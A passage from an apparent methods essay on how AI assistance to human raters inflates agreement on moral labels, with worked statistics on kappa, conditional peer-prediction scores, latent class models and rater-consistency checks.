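In the left-hand column above, a = 0.70 and the labels are balanced. If the assistant chooses its suggestion by tossing a coin, m = 0.5, and if raters copy the suggestion 80% of the time, agreement is 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.028 = 0.828. The labels are still balanced, so kappa rises from 0.40 to (0.828 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.656, although the suggestion carries no information about the cases. On a scale that Landis and Koch introduced in 1977, agreement goes from "fair" to "substantial". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted. A developer who relied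 on them here would approve labels that mostly record coin tosses.

The next table gives agreement for other rates of copying, with kappa in brackets. In the last column, the assistant usually suggests the label most people would have chosen without it (m = 0.8), and the labels are again balanced.

| Chance of copying (c) | Coin-toss suggestion | Suggestion that usually matches people |
|---|---|---|
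| 0 | 0.70 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.40) |
| 0.2 | 0.65 (0.30) | 0.74 (0.49) |
| 0.4 | 0.65 (0.30) | 0.80 (0.59) |
| 0.6 | 0.71 (0.42) | 0.86 (0.71) |
| 0.8 | 0.83 (0.66) | 0.92 (0.85) |

Occasional copying of a random suggestion lowers agreement, because a rater who copies it will often disagree with one who doesn't. With these numbers, agreement rises above its unassisted level only when the copying rate exceeds 57%. If the suggestion usually matches what people think, any amount of copying raises agreement. Real assistants are much closer to this second case, so even modest copying should raise agreement.

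The extra agreement also makes the labels less informative. If five raters each copy 80% of the time, all five copy in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and none of the labels in those cases reflects a rater's own judgment. For balanced labels, kappa is close to the intraclass correlation ρ used earlier to calculate sample sizes. When ρ rises from 0.40 to 0.656, the 1,000 assisted labels are equivalent to about 276 independent ratings, compared with 385 without assistance.

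The model uses the same c for every case, but people probably copy more when a case is hard or they have no firm view. This variation tends to raise agreement further. If raters copied every coin-toss suggestion on half the cases and 60% of them on the other half, c would still average 0.8, but agreement would be 0.856.

Considerations can also inflate agreement if they favor one answer, even though they contain no verdict to copy. In that case, c is the chance that the text's slant determines a rater's answer.

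### What annotators did with suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of shift in the vaccine conversation experiment described earlier. Their 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations, labelling themes rather than moral verdicts. Three groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, and another saw a plain list of tags from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers also tested GPT-4's plain list, with a new control group, on 200 excerpts from conversations held in Boston before its 2021 mayoral election.

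To measure how far people followed the model, they calculated the share of GPT-4's tags that annotators also applied, at three levels of consensus.

| Annotators who applied the tag | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Full consensus was highest, at 38%, in the group that saw answers already highlighted. The highlighting alone made nearly five times as many of GPT-4's tags pass a rule that accepts a tag only when all five annotators choose it, so that rule is less strict than a developer might think.

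The suggestions also raised the models' scores. The researchers treated the majority label as the correct answer and gave each model an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds tags that people rejected or misses tags that people applied. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against unassisted labels, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For one tag, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who uses assisted moral labels to test the assistant, or a model much like it, should expect similarly inflated scores.

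The suggestions made annotators more confident, and assisted annotators thought they understood the community better, but they were no faster and did no better on the questions that checked basic understanding. Those who saw Llama's suggestions were the slowest, taking 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without help, although they also had an extra question to answer.

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. The annotators had 20 tags to keep in mind, and a suggestion may have reminded them of one they would have overlooked. The tag for people who based their vaccine decision on data went from 4 excerpts to 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's list. Someone could read the additional excerpts and check whether the speakers mention data. Moral verdicts often can't be checked this way, because raters who agree on every fact may still disagree about how to judge the act.

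It is also uncertain whether people would follow moral suggestions as readily. Many already have firm views about debts and family privacy, which should make them harder to sway than crowdworkers applying an unfamiliar list of themes. But "acceptable" and "wrong" will both seem defensible in many of the 200 cases, and a rater who is torn has little reason to reject the suggestion.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a smaller effect when people labelled ambiguous videos with or without a model's draft labels. On an agreement score that corrects for chance, assisted annotators scored 0.67 with one another and unassisted annotators 0.62. Their match with a consensus of six annotators barely differed, at 0.64 with assistance and 0.63 without. The comparison with the consensus is weak evidence about quality, because each annotator's own labels formed part of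 it. The researchers say the higher agreement among assisted annotators could reflect less arbitrary variation in where they marked the start and end of an event, or anchoring on the model's draft.

### When disagreement reflects values

Homogenization occurs when labels become more alike because raters saw the same AI text. Schroeder and colleagues say that it "may not be an inherent problem", and little is lost where raters differed only through carelessness. The loss is serious where they differed because of their values. Suppose the three-to-two split over Mira reflects a population in which 60% think she was entitled to tell her parents and 40% think the debt was private. If the assistant's text makes all five raters agree, a model trained on their labels will learn to treat the question as settled. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict loses nothing if the assistant sided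 with the majority.

Some moral disagreement is too regular to be noise. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict individual annotators' labels in the Twitter corpus. A classifier that saw only the tweet had an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100. The score rose to 66.8 when the classifier could also learn how readily each annotator used each label, and to 72.8 when it could learn how each annotator responded to a tweet's content. The second gain can't come only from some annotators applying labels more often than others. But it doesn't prove that their values differ, because an annotator who consistently misread the instructions would be predictable too.

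Hoover and colleagues warned that pressing annotators to agree could inflate agreement and suppress the natural variety of moral judgment. They asked annotators to aim for consistency, but not to match others by taking shortcuts that neglected their own judgment. Trager and colleagues gave similar instructions for the Reddit corpus, though they chose their five main annotators partly for how well they agreed with others. Showing annotators the same AI text could unintentionally make their labels more alike despite such instructions.

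A model may also cite a narrower range of values than the raters do. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared 51,776 human judgments of 1,618 everyday dilemmas with judgments from ten language models. The dilemmas came from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used. People and models each gave a verdict with reasons, and the researchers sorted the values in those reasons into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy came first on both lists, with 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The two lists shared nine values, but the models neglected less common ones, such as inclusivity and communication.

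The models' share of "acceptable" verdicts was close to people's share when nearly everyone agreed about a dilemma. But on dilemmas that split people about evenly, where variety matters most, the GPT models' share was off by an average of roughly 34 percentage points, often because they gave nearly the same verdict every time.

Part of this gap comes from comparing a crowd of people with single models that answered repeatedly. That comparison is the relevant one for assisted labelling, where one model would supply considerations to every rater. But the models included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which newer models have replaced. Nobody in the study read a model's reasons before judging, so we can only guess that raters would adopt the models' narrower range.

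Giving different raters different considerations about the same case may partly remedy this, because they would not all be reading the same argument. Russo and colleagues prompted models with values sampled from those that people cite on similar topics, which increased the diversity of values by 13.1% and improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%. A developer could use this method to generate the considerations.

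### When agreement is a good sign

Raters can also converge because they understand a case better. Suppose that half the unassisted raters notice that Mira agreed to wait until Christmas, and that 85% of those who notice call her act "wrong", compared with 25% of those who don't. Then 55% of raters answer "wrong", and two raters agree 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). If the assistant's text makes everyone notice, 85% answer "wrong" and agreement rises to 74.5%. The raters reach this higher agreement without copying the assistant, and most people would call the new labels better.

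*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) gives some evidence that understanding produces agreement. Three experts and two student assistants decided whether each of 150 texts contained moralizing language, and the experts agreed with one another most. They knew the project's definitions best, but sharing those definitions is itself a reason to agree. In the same study, asking language models to explain their answers increased their agreement with one another but did not improve their predictions.

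Agreement is most useful for finding faults in the unassisted labels. If raters disagree on cases that were clear in the pilot, the instructions may be vague or some raters may not be reading. Low agreement on contested cases is harder to interpret, since it may only reflect a real difference in values. A fall in agreement also doesn't show that assistance did harm. Five raters who all miss the extension may agree completely, and could start to disagree after reading a text that mentions it.

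Comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones, as well as with each other, can help a developer detect copying of random suggestions. In the coin-toss example, two assisted raters agree 83% of the time, but an assisted and an unassisted rater agree only 54% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7), well below the 70% for two unassisted raters. By contrast, in the example where everyone notices the extension, agreement between the two groups rises slightly, from 50.5% to 53.5%. The comparison fails for a more plausible assistant. If the suggestion matches unassisted labels 80% of the time and raters copy it 80% of the time, agreement between the groups rises to 78%. To distinguish this copying from better understanding, a researcher needs statistics that hold the suggestion fixed.

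## Measuring agreement beyond the assistant's suggestion

Two assisted raters may give Mira's case the same label because both followed the assistant, or because both noticed something in the case. Agreement beyond the suggestion is the association between their labels that remains when the researcher holds the suggestion fixed. To measure it, the researcher looks only at cases where the assistant suggested the same verdict and checks whether one rater's label still helps predict the other's.

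### Peer prediction

The idea comes from peer prediction, a family of methods that score people's answers against each other instead of against an answer key. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) explain that these methods suit questions that have no ground truth, such as personal preferences, and questions whose answers are impractical to check. The methods are meant to reward honest reports, so a score has to meet two conditions. A rater must not expect to gain by garbling her labels, for instance by flipping some at random, and raters whose labels are unrelated must score zero on average. A function that meets both conditions is a kind of mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one person's labels from another's.

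*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method called correlated agreement. With two labels, a rater normally earns a point when she and a peer give the same label to the same case, and loses a point when her label for one case matches the peer's label for a different case. The penalty stops raters from gaining by always choosing the common label. A rater who answers "acceptable" every time will often agree with her peers on the same case, but she matches them just as often across different cases, so her score averages zero.

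On average, this score is P_o − P_e, the numerator of kappa, and copying inflates it just as it inflates kappa. In the earlier example where raters copy 80% of an assistant's coin-toss suggestions, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.33. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) observes that all existing peer-prediction methods rely on some knowledge or assumption about how people's information is related. The assumption here is that raters can coordinate only on the case itself, which is false when they see the same AI text.

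### Holding the suggestion fixed

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted correlated agreement to detect crowdworkers who secretly take their answers from a language model. For two labels, their method works as follows:

1. Obtain a model's label, Z, for every case. In the study of 200 cases, Z is the verdict that the assistant suggested. If the assistant gave only considerations, the researcher can ask it for a verdict separately, or have other people judge which side the text favours.
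2. Group the cases by Z.
3. Within a group, pick a case that two raters both labelled, and add a point if their labels match.
4. Pick a different case from the same group, and subtract a point if the first rater's label for the original case matches the second rater's label for the new one.
5. Average over many such draws, then average the groups, weighting each by its share of the cases.

Suppose two raters each follow the suggestion on 80% of the cases where the assistant suggested "wrong". If their labels are otherwise unrelated, both follow it on 64% of those cases (0.8 × 0.8) and neither does on 4%, so they agree on 68%. They also agree 68% of the time when their labels come from different cases in the group, so the score is zero. If instead both follow the suggestion on 70% of the cases, while each still follows it on 80% overall, then neither follows it on 10%. They now agree on 80%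 of the cases, compared with 68% across different cases, so the score is positive.

| | Expected if unrelated | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the suggestion | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Only the first follows it | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Only the second follows it | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Neither follows it | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The differences, ignoring their signs, add up to 0.24. This is the total-variation mutual information for the group. Averaged over groups, it becomes the conditional version:

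I(X₁; X₂ | Z) = Σ_z Pr(z) Σ_{x, x′} | Pr(x, x′ | z) − Pr(x | z) Pr(x′ | z) |

X₁ and X₂ are the two raters' labels, and x and x′ run over the possible labels. If the "wrong" group has 80 of the 200 cases and scores 0.24, while the "acceptable" group has 120 and scores 0.12, the overall score is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.168. The point system in steps 3 and 4 counts only matches, so it gives half the formula's value, which is 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12 for the "wrong" group. A researcher can use either scale but has to report which one.

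The coin-toss example shows why holding the suggestion fixed is useful. Two unassisted raters score 0.40 on the formula. When each copies 80% of the suggestions, kappa rises to 0.656 but the conditional score falls to 0.016, because copying at rate c multiplies the conditional score by (1 − c)², the chance that neither rater copies a given suggestion.

The contrast is much weaker for an assistant that usually suggests what people already think. If the suggestion matches 80% of unassisted labels, two unassisted raters who agree on 70% of cases score only 0.04, because the suggestion predicts most of their agreement. Copying can then lower the score only from 0.04 to nearly zero, and 200 cases may be too few to detect that drop.

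The formula also tends to give scores that are too high in small samples, because it ignores whether chance differences are positive or negative. With two groups of 100 cases, two raters who each follow the suggestion 80% of the time and share nothing else would score about 0.05 on average. The point system avoids this bias if the researcher decides beforehand to count only identical labels as matches, since chance can then make the score negative as well as positive. Alternatively, she can shuffle each rater's labels among the cases within each group to see what score chance alone produces.

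If 50 people label 20 cases each, as the earlier section on design suggested, two raters would share fewer than two cases on average. Aznag and colleagues prove that three or fewer shared cases cannot give an unbiased estimate of any measure of mutual information except one that is always zero. The researcher therefore has to pool data from many pairs of raters. Zhang and colleagues do this when they estimate which labels tend to go together, and they assume that all raters behave alike.

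### How well the method detects copying

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on subjective labels, but not on moral verdicts. In one dataset, five crowdworkers judged whether each of 3,459 social-media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, which had 10,461 pairs of answers, two ordinary labellers and two experts compared two models' answers to the same prompt. The researchers generated labels with five language models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest.

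The method's strongest guarantee requires that, once Z is fixed, a copied label give no information about the honest answer or about anyone else's copied label. Neither condition held, and even two answers from the same model remained related after the researchers conditioned on a third.

Weaker assumptions suffice if cheaters copy or guess on some questions and answer the rest honestly. Given Z, two people's own labels must be more closely related to each other than a model's label is to a person's or two models' labels are to each other. These assumptions held when Z came from the model the cheater used, with one exception. On the preference data, two GPT-4 labels scored 0.256 given a third, while two people's labels scored 0.225.

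To test detection, the researchers replaced up to 20% of labellers with simulated ones who copied a model on every question. They also added simulated labellers who answered at random or nearly always chose the most common label. The table reports the AUC, which is the chance that a real labeller scores higher than a simulated cheater, with GPT-4 as the copied model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

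| Labels | Raw agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning on Z helped a lot on preferences and only slightly on the other labels. It also improved the worst results. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, the AUC on preferences was at most 0.77 with conditioning and at most 0.43 without.

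In a study of open assistance, unlike one of secret copying, the researcher knows which suggestion each rater saw. If she uses that suggestion as Z, the two assumptions that failed for Zhang and colleagues hold automatically, because a copied verdict cannot vary within a group that has the same Z. But Z records only the verdict, not how persuasive the text is. Suppose half the texts that suggest "wrong" are persuasive and raters follow them 95% of the time, while the other half are weak and raters follow them 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but two raters who respond only to the strength of the text score 0.09. To detect this, the researcher can generate several texts with the same verdict for each case and check whether raters who read the same text agree more than raters who read different ones.

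### Copying or persuasion

The method is designed to penalize copying, but it also penalizes a rater who changes her label for a good reason. If the assistant's reasons were so good that everyone followed every suggestion, labels would not vary within a group and the score would be zero, just as if everyone had copied without reading. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish harmful cheating from productive collaboration.

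Shared mistakes can also raise the score. If unassisted raters tend to side with whoever narrates the story, that shared bias will produce agreement beyond the assistant's suggestion. An assistant that retells the events neutrally could lower the score while improving the labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk where models outperform people.

A fall in the score is therefore ambiguous, but a rise is easier to interpret because copying verdicts at a steady rate can only lower the score. If assisted raters score higher than unassisted ones, the assistant's text may have drawn their attention to a fact in the case, or its wording may have swayed them in the same direction.

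Recording first judgments helps tell these explanations apart. Each rater's first label shows whether she already held the suggested view. The researcher can then focus on labels that moved toward the suggestion and subtract the movement in the second-look control group. The researcher can also pair an assisted rater with an unassisted one in steps 3 and 4. The unassisted rater never saw the text, so its wording cannot explain any agreement between their labels beyond the suggestion. In the coin-toss example, such a pair scores 0.08, compared with 0.40 for two unassisted raters.

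The reasons recorded with each label add detail. If Ana's second reason cites a fact she had missed, someone can check it against the case. If she instead gives the assistant's argument, she may have thought it through or merely repeated it.

For longer reasons, Zhang and colleagues describe in an appendix how to compare written answers after removing what they share with a model's text. The researcher represents each answer as a list of numbers, one per topic, subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the model's list, and measures the similarity of what remains. Suppose the assistant says only that debts are private. Ana repeats this and adds that Mira had agreed to wait, while another rater repeats it and adds that the parents could have helped Tom. If each point is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent, their reasons have a similarity of 0.5 before the subtraction and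 0 after it. If the other rater had instead added that Mira had agreed to wait, the similarity after the subtraction would be 1.

Zhang and colleagues tried this method on reviews of 500 scientific papers, scored on 19 aspects such as novelty and clarity. The method detected simulated AI-written reviews better than plain similarity did. For moral reasons, the topics could be the ten principles, including harm, promise-keeping and respect, that annotators chose from in the study by Machidon and colleagues. In that study, the principles that three leading models selected for everyday cases overlapped by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.42 for people. If assisted raters' reasons became as alike as the models', that would suggest the raters had adopted the assistant's reasons. But the subtraction has the same drawback as the score for labels. If the assistant's text mentions the extension, the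 method removes it from Ana's reason even if she went back to the case and checked.

### Latent class models

Peer prediction measures how informative raters are about one another. Latent class models also estimate how often each rater mislabels a case. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard version for patient records, where a patient's "true" response to a question may be unavailable. The model assumes that every case belongs to a hidden class, here "acceptable" or "wrong", that each rater has her own error rates for each class, and that raters err independently given the class.

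If each of three raters is equally likely to err on either class and the classes are equally common, we can calculate each rater's accuracy from their agreement rates. Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Under the model, each of these numbers is the product of two raters' skills, where skill is twice a rater's accuracy minus 1. The first rater's skill squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% and 70% for the second and third raters.

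With more raters and unequal classes, a computer alternates between two steps. It estimates each rater's error rates from its current guess about the classes, then updates the guess, giving more weight to reliable raters, until the results settle. The second step uses the formula

Pr(class k | labels) ∝ π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_j)

where π_k is how common class k is and θ_j(k, y_j) is the chance that rater j gives her actual label, y_j, to a case in that class. Suppose the classes are equally common, the three raters who called Mira's act "acceptable" are each 65% accurate, and the two who called it "wrong" are each 95% accurate. The model then puts the probability of "wrong" at 98%, despite the majority.

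Shared AI text breaks the assumption that raters err independently. In the coin-toss example, unassisted raters agree on 70% of cases, which implies an accuracy of 82% if the assumption holds. Assisted raters agree on 83%, which implies an accuracy of 90%. The model's estimates would therefore suggest that the help nearly halved the raters' errors, although the suggestions were random. The 90% is actually how often the assisted raters' labels match the suggestion, which the model treats as the true class. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), a study of medical tests, concludes that such estimates "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption fails.

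Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that latent class models underestimate error rates under fairly general conditions. In one of his examples, a survey asked 954 graduates in three ways whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade. A latent class model estimated that 2.1% of those who had received a D or F denied it when asked directly. According to university records, 26.2% did. People who forget or hide a bad grade probably do so however the question is worded, and the model treats their consistent answers as true. Raters misled by the same AI text would also give consistent wrong answers.

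Zhang and colleagues tested copying more directly by simulating cheaters who copied AI preferences. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, the Dawid–Skene model detected them with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.85 for the conditioned method. When they copied GPT-3.5, Dawid–Skene did better, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.91. Zhang and colleagues explain that older methods work well when copied answers stand out from everyone else's.

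### Allowing for correlated errors

Zhang and Martinez (2026) relax the independence assumption by adding one parameter in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. In their beta-binomial model, each case has its own probability of receiving a positive label, drawn from a distribution around the average for its class, so some cases are mislabeled by most raters. The new parameter, ρ, is the correlation between two ratings of the same case that remains after accounting for its class. Unlike ρ, the intraclass correlation used earlier for sample sizes includes differences between classes.

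They tested the beta-binomial model on 52,500 judgments by seven language models about whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each language model judged each item ten times under each of three prompts. On the evenly balanced half of the benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When a statistical model assumed independence, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value computed from human labels in all 42 settings. On the balanced half, the beta-binomial intervals contained that value in 90% of settings but were about twelve times as wide.

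Even where the correction applies, it generally needs at least five ratings per case, which the invented study only just provides. With more ratings, it can still underestimate the error rates. In simulations with ten ratings per case and a ρ of 0.90, the two error rates added up to 0.25, but the model estimated their sum at only about 0.06.

Zhang and Martinez studied repeated answers from one model, and their correction would not solve the problem of people who read the same text. In the coin-toss example, assisted labels are almost uncorrelated (about 0.04) once the suggestion is fixed. A beta-binomial model could fit them well by treating the suggestion as the class, and would still give a high accuracy estimate. Their extension for estimating a treatment's effect doesn't help either, because it assumes that the treatment leaves error rates unchanged, an assumption that an assistance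 study needs to test.

A better approach is to include the assistant's suggestion in the model. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that an analyst must know which tests depend on one another to account for that dependence. In an assistance study, she knows which labels were assisted, so she can analyse assisted and unassisted labels together and let the suggestion directly affect the assisted ones, whatever the item's latent class. The unassisted labels then help to keep the latent classes from simply matching the suggestions.

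### What a latent class means for a moral label

Even without an assistant, the hidden class is just the division of cases that best explains the pattern of agreement, and it can be unclear what that division represents. Spencer raises this problem for jury verdicts. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution failed to prove it, the correct verdict is "guilty" on the facts and "not guilty" under the law's standard of proof. In Mira's case, the class might reflect what people would conclude after reflection, what most raters' upbringing taught them, or how most of them read the word "acceptable".

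This affects what a rater's "error rate" means. *Beyond Human Judgment* used a version of the Dawid–Skene model to infer which texts expressed moral values, then scored people and AI models against the result. By that standard, people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average and the AI models missed 19.4%. But an annotator who consistently applied a narrower idea of moral language would also appear to miss a lot. In the study of 200 cases, a rater who thinks debts are private could look unreliable only because most of the others disagree.

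Other models do not assume a single right answer. Cultural consensus theory, which *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extends with machine learning, treats the hidden answer as a group's shared belief. It can allow several groups with incompatible answers, and it estimates which group each person belongs to and how closely she follows its consensus. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (2019) instead gives each item a distribution of subjective labels. Mira's case could then be 60% "acceptable" and 40% "wrong" without anyone having made a mistake.

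For moral labels, these models are easier to defend than one with a single hidden truth, and they allow another test of assistance. A researcher could look for groups with different standards among the unassisted raters and check whether the same groups appear among the assisted ones. If some unassisted raters valued openness in families and others valued privacy, but only the second group appeared among the assisted raters, the assistant's text may have replaced some raters' values with those it expressed. Five raters per condition are too few to find such groups, so the study would need many more people, each labelling enough cases to reveal a pattern.

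## Checking whether raters are consistent

Agreement statistics compare raters with one another. A researcher can also compare each rater with herself by giving her the same case twice, or two versions of it, and checking whether her labels are consistent. This doesn't require an answer key either, and it is most relevant to two meanings of "better": labels that are less affected by irrelevant features, and labels that are more faithful to the rater's own values. If Ana calls Mira's act "wrong" on Monday and "acceptable" two weeks later without learning anything new, then at least one label misstates her view, or she has no settled view.

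### Four checks

Test-retest stability is how often a rater gives the same case the same label on a later occasion:

stability = repeated cases with the same label both times / all repeated cases

Suppose Ana labels 20 cases again after two weeks and gives 17 of them the same label. Her stability is 85%. Some of those matches would occur by chance, so the kappa formula applies here too. If she answers "acceptable" 70% of the time in both sessions, she would match herself by chance on 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). Her kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.64.

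For routine labelling, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. The repeats should preferably come in another session, with at least 20 other items in between. In the invented study, 5–8% of 200 cases is only 10 to 16, so the researcher would have to repeat about 10% to reach 20. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate for one rater. If her true stability is 85%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Pooling five raters reduces it to about 7 points, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between raters.

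Framing consistency is the same proportion for two wordings of one case:

framing consistency = pairs of equivalent wordings with the same label / all such pairs

Some labels change even when the wording stays the same, so the effect of rewording is the rate of change between wordings minus the rate on exact repetition. If 22% of labels change between wordings and 15% change on exact repetition, rewording accounts for 7 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made this comparison for language models, whose labels changed on 4% to 13% of unaltered cases, depending on the model.

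The two wordings have to describe the same facts. "Mira told her parents about the debt" and "Mira exposed her brother's debt to her parents" do not, because "exposed" contains a judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of their altered dilemmas. Both found the central conflict intact in every one. They also checked for unintended changes and unnatural prose, and 94% of the dilemmas passed all the checks.

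Order consistency uses the same formula, with two orders in place of two wordings. The researcher can reverse the order of the two labels on the form, the facts in the story, or the considerations in the assistant's text. She can also vary which case comes before Mira's, since a rater who has just read about a theft may find a family disclosure trivial. Order affects even professional philosophers' judgments.

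Judgments are transitive if a rater who judges act A worse than B, and B worse than C, also judges A worse than C. To test for this, the researcher has to ask which of two acts is worse, because the labels "acceptable" and "wrong" only sort cases into two groups and can't violate the rule. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes scoring each annotator by the share of three-item sets with transitive answers, corrected for chance with the kappa formula. If annotators must choose one item from each pair, six of the eight possible answer patterns are transitive, so someone who guesses will be transitive 75% of the time. If they can also call a pair equal, 13 of 27 patterns are transitive, or 48%.

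For example, a rater who can't declare ties and is transitive on 36 of 40 sets has a raw score of 90% and a corrected score of (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.60. Amidei thinks the 75% chance rate makes this version too weak to be useful and prefers to allow ties. A researcher can collect all the answers for a transitivity check in one session, whereas a test-retest check requires paying people to repeat work and gives them time to grow tired and careless. But vague questions can lead even a careful rater to produce cycles, because the rater may compare A with B by the harm done, B with C by the disrespect shown, and C with A by the promise broken.

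Comparisons also provide a check on the labels. If Ana labels Mira's act "wrong" and another act "acceptable" but says the other act is worse, her answers are inconsistent.

The researcher should calculate transitivity for each rater before pooling their answers. Three raters can each have a transitive ranking, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, while the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Averaging can also produce an order that was not in the original answers. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five language models choose the worse of two moral violations, in 12 sets of choices. Averaging each model's answers over the sets gave a transitive ranking of moral principles for four of the five models. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

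### When labels should change

A rater who answers "acceptable" to everything is perfectly stable and unaffected by wording or order. If she calls every pair of acts equally bad, her comparisons are also perfectly transitive. Each check therefore needs to be paired with a second check where a good rater's answers would differ.

| Answers should stay the same when | Answers should be able to change when |
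|---|---|
| The same case comes back | The case comes back with a new fact, such as that Mira never agreed to wait until Christmas |
| The wording changes but the facts do not | A small change of wording alters the facts, such as "refused to wait" for "agreed to wait" |
| The facts appear in a different order | The events happen in a different order, such as Mira telling her parents before she agrees to wait |
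| A new comparison follows from earlier ones | One act is plainly worse than the other |

A relevant change doesn't have to flip every rater's label. Ana may think telling the parents is wrong regardless of what Mira had agreed to. The researcher can measure how much the share of "wrong" labels changes across all raters, or ask for ratings from 1 to 7, which can show smaller shifts. She should also write down beforehand which way she expects the labels or ratings to shift.

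Ghafouri and colleagues ran both kinds of test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of comparisons, and one person rated one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and the other 0. In four other pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. People rated the less harmful request at least about 15 points higher in 7.9% of comparisons. These results come from only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse.

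The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines both requirements in one number:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a rater's average ratings differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much her repeated ratings of one case differ. If she rates k cases n times each, the two parts are

discrimination = n × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (k − 1)

inconsistency = Σ(rating − case average)² / (k × (n − 1))

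In the next table, three invented raters judge three cases twice, from 1 ("fine") to 7 ("very wrong").

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend arrives ten minutes late | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Mira tells her parents about the debt | 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 2 |
| A man sells his brother's bicycle without asking | 5, 6 | 4, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Discrimination | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
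| CWS | 16 | 0 | 0.44 |

Ben is as consistent as Ana, but he gives lateness and theft similar ratings. Chloe's ratings vary more between occasions than between cases. Random ratings would vary about as much between occasions as between cases, so a score near 1 is not evidence of skill.

A rater who always sides with the narrator would still get a high CWS score. The ratio can also rise when raters overlook more of the facts that matter. Suppose unassisted raters change 60% of their labels after a relevant edit and 20% after an irrelevant one, a ratio of 3, while assisted raters change 45% and 10%, a ratio of 4.5. A researcher should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

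Mistaking a rater's distinctions between items for inconsistency can also distort decisions about which raters to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency without repeated items, by comparing how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. But an attentive annotator will rate a question about the warning signs of self-harm differently from a request for methods, so her ratings will vary within the theme.

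Annotators with below-average variation on this measure rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest. The filter therefore selected for stricter annotators, who were not necessarily more reliable. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the low-variation group flipped the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the high-variation group flipped 11. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects majority labels, but weak evidence about how many labels are wrong because of inconsistency.

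### How consistent people are without help

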